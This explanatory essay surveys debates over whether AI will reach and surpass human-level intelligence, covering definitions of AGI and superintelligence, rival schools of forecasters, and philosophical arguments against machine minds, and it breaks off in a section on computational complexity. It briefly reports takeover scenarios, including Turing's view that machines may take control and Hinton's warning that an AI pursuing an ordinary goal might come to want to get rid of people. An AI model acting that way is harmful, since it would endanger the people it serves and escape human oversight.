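# Whether AI must reach and surpass human-level intelligence

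## What do human-level AI, superintelligence and "necessary" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things people do with their minds, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Since the field began in the 1950s, many of its researchers have wanted to build a machine with the full breadth of human ability, and some have expected far more capable machines to follow. Many of the largest AI companies now aim to build a human-level machine within the next decade. People disagree about whether AI will reach and surpass human-level intelligence, whether anything could stop it, and whether anyone needs it to. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "human-level", "superintelligence" and "must" each have several meanings.

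### Basic terms

Narrow AI does one task or works in one field. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. General AI can handle a wide range of tasks, including some that its makers did not foresee.

Most current AI systems that could be called general are built on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. During training, a computer sets those numbers by running the model over enormous amounts of text, comparing each prediction with the word that came next, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward answers that people rate highly or that pass an automated check.

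Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Scaling means improving AI with more compute, more data and larger models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Effective compute also takes better algorithms into account. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the calculation, effective compute has tripled.

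A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with one another or with people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. For example, an agent could fill in and file a tax return, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions about tax.

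### Human-level AI

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term most commonly means an AI system about as able as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, and the computer scientist Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

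The common definition leaves open which tasks count and which people AI should be compared with. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, try to settle both questions with a scale that separately rates how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | Name of a general system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
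| 2 Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Smart speakers | Competent AGI |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Image generators | Expert AGI |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | Exceptional AGI |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Artificial superintelligence |

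A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits what most earlier writers meant by AGI. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a higher bar, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match this definition to level 4. They put the chatbots of September 2023 at level 1. Some writers think AI has reached AGI since then, and some think it already had. The scale does not specify what share of tasks counts as "most". It also has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this simplification in 2025; they proposed five grades.

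Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would test the system against them on ten mental faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition. The median adult in most countries cannot translate from Japanese at all, so a program with a beginner's Japanese would beat the median adult but lose badly to the median translator. Two people could look at the same results and disagree, without either being mistaken, about whether the program had reached human level.

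An AI system's abilities may be jagged, far above people's at some tasks and far below them at others. Some researchers conclude that AGI is not a threshold, since no single quantity crosses a line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of AGI forecasting, argues in response that if AGI means expert performance on every task, the definition stays coherent however uneven the progress. Uneven progress does make intermediate results harder to interpret. A system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent.

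### Superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest, so a machine that is superhuman only at chess or protein folding does not qualify.

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the book, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. The differences have practical effects.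 Someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thought the differences need not last, because each form could eventually build the others.

Genewein and colleagues set the most demanding of these thresholds. They define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, which is the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every field of human activity. Their example is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outdo them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

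The definition specifies 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, the human standard would keep rising, and in the extreme case a group of experts could first build an ASI and then hand it the problem.

This bar is much higher than the top level in the table. A machine might beat every individual at every task and still lose to an entire research field. A machine that was at expert level in everything, but no higher, would also fall below the bar, though Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a lesser kind of superintelligence. An argument that superintelligence is near may therefore hold for one definition but not another. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are, so there may never be a machine that is simply equal to a person.

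### Intelligence without a human yardstick

All these definitions measure machines against people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a measure that does not. An IQ score, they pointed out, only ranks a person within a group, which is of little use when one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude. They began from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

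$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent under test, and μ is an environment, which can be anything that responds to actions and gives rewards, such as a game, a maze or a market. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in a given environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so a ten-bit description gives a weight of about a thousandth and a twenty-bit description about a millionth. The sum Υ is the agent's intelligence, defined as its average success across all computable tasks, with simple tasks counting most.

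Deep Blue scores very low. It gets nearly all the reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A simple program that records which actions have earned rewards and repeats them scores higher.

The result is a continuum, with an agent that acts at random near the bottom. At the top is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the best expected outcome. People differ from one another, so they occupy a range somewhere in between. Legg and Hutter were not sure that this range is very high, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The formula has no term for humans, and nothing in it changes at their level. Human level on this scale is the point evolution has reached, rather than a natural stopping point.

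The measure has several weaknesses. K is not computable, so nobody can calculate an exact score or build AIXI. The ranking of two agents can also change with the choice of reference machine, in effect the programming language used to count the bits. The preference for simple environments rests on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. More important for the present question, a scale that continues past humans does not show that engineers can build systems that reach those higher scores. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains.

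### Whether human intelligence is general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) think it is wrong to use people as the model of generality, as the concept of AGI does. They argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people mistake these for the whole range of tasks because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. It is not especially hard to write a program that plays much better than he does, so he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

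Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain, like a Turing machine (the standard idealised model of a computer), is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They have the stronger argument here, because a comparison between actual machines and actual people has to include those limits.

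Their case against the existing definitions is weaker. They call human-centred definitions of AGI inconsistent because a list of human tasks is not general. But a machine that matched the median adult on most cognitive tasks would have the same effects on the world whether or not we called it "general". They anticipate this objection and argue that wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field, since it can lead researchers to imitate people when they could aim for something else. That is a reason to choose a different goal, but it does not make the human threshold meaningless. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the related argument that "human-level" is a sociological comparison with no fixed reference point and so cannot ground a theoretical definition. It is such a comparison, but it can still be useful, as "professional-level" is when judging a tennis opponent.

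If the objection is right, human intelligence can no longer be treated as a summit, and a single date on which AGI "arrives" becomes much less interesting. The question remains whether machines will outdo people at the things people do and care about. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with the goal of superhuman adaptable intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This goal is close to Bostrom's superintelligence, but they doubt that one all-purpose model is the way to reach it, since a specialist in protein folding should do that job better than a machine that also folds laundry. The objection therefore bears more on the design of superhuman AI than on its likelihood. Even a team of specialists can count as one system. Burnell and colleagues would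 test a system together with its built-in tools and modules, and the ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe may consist of millions of instances.

### Five meanings of "must"

Someone who says that AI must surpass people, or that this is necessary, may be making any of five claims:

1. It is possible in principle. No law of physics or logic forbids it.
2. Known methods can reach it, without some discovery that nobody has yet made.
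3. It is likely by a certain date.
4. It is unavoidable. Somebody will build it whatever people decide.
5. It is needed. People cannot reach some goal, such as a cure for a disease, without it.

The Moon landing shows how each of these can be true while the next is false. In 1900 a landing was physically possible, but no engineer knew how to achieve one. By 1950 engineers understood large rockets well enough to see how it might be done, but a landing by 1955 was very unlikely. In January 1969, after astronauts had circled the Moon, a landing within the year was likely, and the American government could still have cancelled it. Even if rivalry between the superpowers had made a landing unavoidable, that would not mean anyone needed one to live longer or eat better.

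The claims in the list also don't always depend on the ones before them. A forecaster may think superintelligence is likely by 2040 while doubting that any known method will produce it, because they expect someone to find a better one. Something can also be needed without being possible, as when a patient needs a cure that cannot exist.

Arguments about AI often shift from one claim to another unnoticed. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) give what they call Gabor's Law as one reason companies pursue AGI. According to this maxim, people end up building whatever technology makes possible. Taken literally, this means that any technology that is possible is also unavoidable. But El Louadi and Ben Romdhane hold that definitions of AGI and superintelligence cannot establish an inevitable course, and that politics and regulation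 also shape what companies build.

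## Who are the digital utopians, the techno-sceptics and those between them?

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sorted people by when, if ever, they think AI will match humans at every cognitive task, and whether they think that will be good for humanity. Matching humans at every task is a higher bar than the usual definition of AGI. Three of the four resulting groups are schools of thought that each include well-known AI researchers. Tegmark called the fourth group Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

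| School | When will AI match people? | Will that be good? | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital utopians | Mostly within 20 to 100 years | Almost certainly | Let it develop freely |
| Techno-sceptics | Not for hundreds of years | Too early to ask | Work on nearer problems |
| Beneficial-AI movement | Quite possibly this century | Not guaranteed | Start safety research |
| Luddites | No date given | No | Oppose AI |

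Digital utopians and techno-sceptics both see no need to worry about human-level AI. Utopians expect it to turn out well, and sceptics don't expect it to arrive for a very long time.

Tegmark helped found the beneficial-AI movement. He describes the two rival schools by how certain they are and gives his own the modest position between them, so a utopian or a sceptic might have classified the views differently.

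### Digital utopians

The idea that machines will overtake people is as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing (1951) proposed machines that would store memories, index their experiences and learn from something like an education, with a little randomness added. He thought they would soon outstrip our "feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s.

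The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect. The title of his 1988 book *Mind Children* presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, and Tegmark credits the book with inspiring a generation of utopians. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil cited the long exponential growth of computing power to argue that technological change would irreversibly transform human life by about 2045. His 2024 sequel kept that date and his earlier forecast of 2029 for human-level AI.

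Tegmark considers Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, the most influential utopian. At a party in California in July 2015, he heard Page argue with Elon Musk that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Page also argued that life would have to be digital to spread through the galaxy. He worried that alarm about AI would delay digital life, or that the military would take over the technology. Page seldom speaks in public, so most people know his view through the account of Tegmark, who disagreed with him.

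Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being "specieist", of treating some forms of life as inferior because they are made of silicon. The accusation shows why two people can predict the same events and give opposite answers to Tegmark's second question. Someone who values digital minds as highly as human ones could expect them to displace humanity and still call the result good, while Musk would call it a catastrophe.

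Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He defended digital utopianism at a 2015 conference that Tegmark helped to organise. Ten years later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton still thought it inevitable that digital intelligence would succeed humanity, but he doubted that large language models would lead to it. He said they imitate what people have written and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions.

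### Techno-sceptics

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the sceptics their best-known line when he said, "Fearing a rise of killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He also told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk might be a harmful distraction that slowed progress. In July 2025 he was still calling AGI overhyped. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, Ng does care about AI safety, and gives priority to short-term problems because he expects the long-term ones to arrive later. He therefore disagrees with the beneficial-AI movement mostly about when the long-term problems will arrive.

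Rodney Brooks, whose company makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, told Tegmark in December 2014 that he was completely sure superhuman AGI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark emailed to ask whether he meant 99 percent, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%. Just isn't going to happen."

Tegmark's label "techno-sceptic" covers several claims. One sceptic thinks superhuman AI is impossible, another thinks it is centuries away, and Brooks ruled it out for one lifetime. Different evidence bears on each claim. The Future of Life Institute answers the claim of impossibility by arguing that a brain is matter arranged to compute, and that no law of physics forbids a better arrangement. If that is right, it refutes the first sceptic but not Ng or Brooks, since neither appealed to a law of physics. Fast progress is evidence against the prediction that superhuman AI is centuries away,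 but not necessarily against the view that no machine could ever really think, however well it performed.

Brooks's 100 percent is hard to defend on the evidence available in 2014. Experts have a poor record of ruling technologies out. Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Enthusiasts have often expected progress too soon. The founders of AI expected, in their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

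Brooks has published a scorecard of his own technology forecasts every January since 2018. In mid-2026, he retired the original tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), partly because many things had gone in directions that nobody expected when he drew them up. His scepticism now rests heavily on the view that a technology needs decades, "essentially a human lifetime", to spread widely enough to reshape the world economy. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* takes a similar view. This is a much safer claim than the one he made in 2014, because it could be true even if a superhuman machine were running in a laboratory tomorrow.

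Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works in Paris, rejects "superintelligence" as a science-fiction term. He told Arthur Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that talking about it is harmless until it becomes the dominant way of talking about AI. He would rather study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. A few weeks before the interview, a young researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Jordan attributed such warnings to naive 25-year-olds, many of them not engineers, who work in circles where these discussions are common. That may explain why the idea spreads in Silicon Valley, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true, and some people who give the same warning are older than Jordan.

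### The beneficial-AI movement

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, is Tegmark's main example of the position between the digital utopians and the techno-sceptics. When they first met, in Paris in June 2014, Russell said that progress in AI had convinced him that human-level AI was a real possibility this century. He was hopeful, but thought a good outcome depended on answering questions so hard that research on them had to start decades in advance. People can accept this without thinking the danger is likely, just as homeowners can buy insurance without expecting a fire.

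Earlier that year Tegmark and four others had founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose first major goal was to make AI safety a respectable research subject. Many worried researchers kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist. In January 2015 the institute brought leading AI researchers, economists and lawyers to a beach resort in Puerto Rico. It charged them nothing and banned journalists. The participants agreed on an open letter, which more than eight thousand people eventually signed. Its gist was that the field should aim for beneficial intelligence rather than intelligence of any kind. Musk pledged money for the research.

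Participants did not agree on when human-level AI would arrive. In a poll at the conference, some researchers guessed that it was hundreds of years away or more. The median answer was 2055 according to *Life 3.0* and 2045 according to the institute's website. Participants whose estimates differed by centuries could still sign the same letter, because signing it only meant agreeing that the subject deserved work.

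Russell and the institute have since gone further. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Russell signed the statement and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

### Stopping it

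None of Tegmark's categories fits people who expect superintelligence soon and want it stopped very well. They are neither utopians nor sceptics, and they want more than safety research. They also differ from Tegmark's Luddites, who oppose AI itself. These people oppose only superintelligence, and many of them have spent their careers building other kinds of AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible. Within a year he had begun to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and he began working on how to make one benevolent. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt.

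The position had become prominent by late 2026. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported that some people in the AI industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. Tolga Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written with Andrea Miotti for the campaign group ControlAI, cited OpenAI's statement that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, its most dangerous rating, in one of its systems. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that made such judgements.

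The map leaves these people out partly because both its questions are about what will happen, not what people want. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked the public how soon AI would outperform people and whether that would be good, and separately whether they wanted superintelligence at all. He added that people should decide what future they want instead of asking what will happen, "as if the future is predetermined".

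### Superintelligence as a political instrument

Some critics reject the whole debate. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in *Noema* in December 2025, James O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence is a strategy for power. The people who warn most loudly about it, he says, such as Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, are also building it. They present themselves as reluctant guardians, which makes them seem indispensable and steers discussion away from their companies' conduct and towards puzzles about machine minds. A hypothetical catastrophe then gets more attention than warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates or moderators traumatised by the material they screen.

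O'Sullivan calls one part of this process the manufacture of inevitability. Executives say that AGI is coming whether people like it or not. Investors put in money because it seems near, researchers go where the funding is, and governments hold back from regulating for fear of hampering their national champions. Other approaches to AI lose funding, which leaves fewer alternatives to the future that was forecast. He also points out that since the middle of the last century, forecasters have been placing human-level AI a couple of decades away, which is near enough to justify investment now but too distant for anyone to be held to the prediction.

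O'Sullivan's argument is strongest against the claim that nobody can stop superintelligence. If a technology arrives because people chose to fund it, they could have chosen not to, and a company that says "we can't stop progress" has an obvious interest in being believed. Brooks, who shares few of O'Sullivan's political views on technology, also complains about "hype-notists" who manipulate capital markets with their promises.

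The argument is much weaker as a reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible or likely, because a forecast can be both profitable and correct. Turing had nothing to sell in 1951, and many of those now calling for a prohibition would lose work or influence if it were enacted. O'Sullivan largely concedes the point by setting the factual question aside. He writes that what matters is "who benefits from making us believe" that AGI is coming, but a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI also needs to know whether it is coming.

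### Floridi's two churches

In spring 2015, the philosopher Luciano Floridi divided the field differently in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. His "Singularitarians" believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may dominate humanity, and that the present generation must either prevent it or make it benign. His "AItheists" believe that computers can never think because they only manipulate symbols, and that there is therefore nothing to discuss.

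Floridi's use of "Singularitarian" is easy to misread. Enthusiasts had used the word for themselves, and Kurzweil still did in 2005, but Floridi's examples are Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, who were all worried about AI. Most of his Singularitarians would belong to Tegmark's beneficial-AI movement, and Page, who was not afraid, would fit neither of Floridi's groups. In some respects Floridi's division is better than Tegmark's. It separates people who think AI is impossible from those who think it is remote, and it has a place for those who want to prevent superintelligence, though it groups them with those who only want to make it safe.

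Floridi sided with neither camp. He thought true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody knew how to begin engineering it. He argued that many logical possibilities deserve no attention, such as the possibility that an unknown relative has just died and left you ten million dollars. He offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a well-known contest based on the Turing test by July 2018, but none did.

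He is right that logical possibility is a poor reason to worry, but the rest of his case depended on the engineering of the time, which has since changed. When he reworked the essay in 2016 as *Should we be afraid of AI?*, his example of the state of the art was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because users had taught it to praise Hitler.

More recently Floridi has described AI as a new kind of agency. The Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* summarises a lecture in which he holds that AI systems solve problems and act effectively without any understanding. No test result could refute this, because he would count any success as another case of effective action without intelligence. For the same reason, his view is no argument against superintelligence in the sense that matters for forecasting, which concerns what a machine can do. A system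 with no intelligence in Floridi's terms could still outperform every research institute in the world.

### Who changed their minds, and why

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known convert. When he left Google in 2023, he said he no longer expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people. He was persuaded partly by what language models could already do, such as explain why a joke is funny. He also argued that digital hardware lets thousands of copies of one model each study something different and then pool what they have learned by combining the changes to their adjustable numbers, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in sentences. In September 2026, after Hinton had briefed American senators, Jason Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026) reported Hinton's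 warning that an AI pursuing an ordinary goal might derive subgoals that led it to want to get rid of people.

Other changes have been smaller and have gone in both directions. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), people began to expect AGI much sooner in early 2025, after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. In the second half of the year, people pushed their forecasts back to later dates than they had given before those models appeared. Around the end of 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree.

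Press reports can exaggerate these swings. *AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo had said that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. But the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several newspapers had compared two different statistics. The old figure was a mode, the single most likely year, and the new one was a median, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A forecaster who thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but spreads much of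 the remaining probability over the following decades, might have a median of 2030 from the start. If that median later moves to 2031, a reporter who compares it with the original mode will report a four-year delay, although the forecast has moved by only one year. Some newspapers also attributed a date to Kokotajlo that was based on a colleague's assumptions.

By November 2026 expected timelines had shortened again. John Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and might set off a runaway loop. Almost all the changes in opinion since 2025 have concerned Tegmark's first question, the date, as people revised their answers when new systems did better or worse than they expected. His second question has not been tested in the same way, because nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence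 would do.

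## Could a machine match the human mind at all?

Anyone who forecasts when AI will match people assumes that human-level AI is possible in principle. This is the weakest thing people can mean when they say AI "must" reach human-level intelligence, but some philosophers and mathematicians reject even this. Others accept it but argue that nobody will ever be able to build such a machine. If any of them is right, it matters little how fast AI has been improving.

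### The argument from physics

The case for possibility has three premises:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system.
3. A simulated brain that responded as a real one does would have the same abilities.

There is strong evidence that the brain is a physical system. Biologists have found nothing in it but cells, molecules and electrical signals that obey the same laws as the rest of nature, and a stroke or a dose of anaesthetic can change or stop thought. Anyone who rejects the premise has to believe that something non-physical intervenes in the brain and changes what people say and do. Believing that consciousness is non-physical isn't enough, because if it merely accompanied the activity of neurons, the neurons would still produce behaviour on their own. The philosopher David Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical,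 but he sees little evidence that it intervenes in this way.

The claim that a computer can simulate any physical system is less secure. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that a simple idealised machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a person could follow with pencil and paper. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to physical systems, proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite one. An ordinary computer cannot simulate quantum systems exactly, so he described a quantum computer that could. Physicists call his proposal the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, and nobody has proved it. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar assumption as widely accepted but not entirely undisputed, and name the mathematician Roger Penrose as a dissenter.

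The philosopher John Searle objected to the third premise. He argued that a simulated brain would understand nothing, just as a simulated storm gets no one wet. He may be right about understanding, but a simulation can still have real abilities. A simulated calculator gives correct sums, and if a simulated engineer designed sound bridges, people could build and use them.

If the premises are true, no law of nature forbids a machine with human abilities. But that is very little evidence that anyone can build one. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ particles, and no planned computer could track them all. The same reasoning implies that a computer could simulate every molecule in a hurricane, which nobody expects to see. Encouragingly, the brain weighs only about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so human ability does not require an enormous machine.

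### Emulation and evolution

In 2010 Chalmers defended a stronger claim, that human-level AI will exist within centuries unless something prevents it, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. The claim was the first premise of a longer argument about superintelligence, and he gave two main reasons for it.

One argument is that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. If what matters is how nerve cells signal to one another, an emulation may only need to track about 86 billion neurons and their connections, rather than individual particles, though nobody knows whether that is enough detail. Emulation would not require a theory of intelligence, just as a monk could copy a book in a language he couldn't read. The argument's weak point is its prediction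 that science will get that far. Chalmers based this on the steady progress of biology and computing, in which he saw no sign of a limit. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but it does not show that anyone will be able to record a living brain in the necessary detail.

His other reason was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. The argument shows that human intelligence needs no designer cleverer than humans and that it can develop from very simple nervous systems through small changes. How difficult that process is remains unclear. Evolution had billions of years and an immense number of organisms to work with, and luck may also have played a part. Anyone who asks how hard it was must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it failed to evolve on a billion others, so the fact that it evolved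 on Earth is weak evidence that the process was easy.

Chalmers treated whether human-level AI is possible as a separate question from when it might arrive. He thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

### Gödel's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument against machine minds starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules that a computer can follow to derive theorems from those axioms. For any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". The system cannot prove the sentence, which is what the sentence states, so the sentence is true.

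In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the limits of formal systems separate minds from machines. A computer that does mathematics corresponds to some formal system, he reasoned, so there are formulae that it cannot prove "but which we can see to be true" (quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, 2025). He concluded that for any machine offered as a model of the mind, a person can do something that the machine cannot.

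Penrose later gave a subtler version. Suppose a mathematician's entire powers of proof amount to a system F, and she comes to believe this. Because she trusts her own methods, she thinks F proves only truths. She adds the statement "I am F" to F, which gives a larger system F′, and she can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence, so she has gone beyond F′ and therefore beyond F, which contradicts the assumption that her powers of proof amount to F.

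The usual reply is that people cannot see as much as Lucas and Penrose suppose. Gödel's theorem shows only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a computer can prove that conditional as well as a person can. To assert the sentence itself, one must know that the system is consistent. Nobody knows this about the whole of human mathematical reasoning, and great logicians have trusted inconsistent systems. In 1902 Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of his work on the foundations of arithmetic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him, pointing out a contradiction in his system. A mathematician could therefore be a machine with a Gödel sentence that she cannot recognise as true.

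The argument also assumes that the machine never contradicts itself, but a program can guess, make mistakes and correct them, as people do. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* tries to answer the argument another way, by distinguishing an artificial intelligence from the computer it runs on. This doesn't help, because a program cannot compute anything its computer cannot.

Penrose concluded that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps connected with quantum mechanics. Chalmers pointed out that even if Penrose were right, engineers might build a machine that used the same processes, though it would not be a computer in the ordinary sense. The limit would also matter little in practice, because a machine that could not recognise the truth of one peculiar sentence about itself might still surpass every mathematician on the questions mathematicians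 ask.

### Skill and background understanding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s, when most researchers were trying to write intelligence down as facts and rules. He argued that skilled people don't work from rules. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor specified, but an experienced driver responds to the feel of the car and the road, and often can't explain how.

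Dreyfus also argued that understanding depends on a background that nobody could write out in full. Someone who hears that a guest left her shoes at the door knows that the shoes are hers, that she is now indoors and that she will want them back. A programmer could add these facts to a database, but the program would then need rules for deciding which of its millions of facts matter at a given moment, rules for applying those rules, and so on.

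Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was criticising. From 1984 a project called Cyc paid people to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and after decades of work it had not produced anything like general intelligence. But neural networks can learn a skill from examples without anyone stating its rules. Strong players of the board game Go often cannot explain why a move looks right, and for decades Go programs with hand-written rules were weak. AlphaGo learned to judge positions from human games and from playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Chalmers noted that Dreyfus's argument allowed for this, since a brain that does not follow explicit rules can still be a mechanism.

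Dreyfus also argued that people acquire their background understanding by having bodies and needs and by growing up among other people. A language model has none of these, though it has learned a great deal about shoes and doors from text. If he was right, a system trained only on text may always lack some of this understanding. That would be a reason to give machines bodies and experience, but it would not rule out human-level machines.

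### Learning human behaviour from data

A newer argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much calculation a problem requires. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is a form of computation and that human-level AI is possible in principle. But they argue that building it is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the AI must handle that no real project could supply them.

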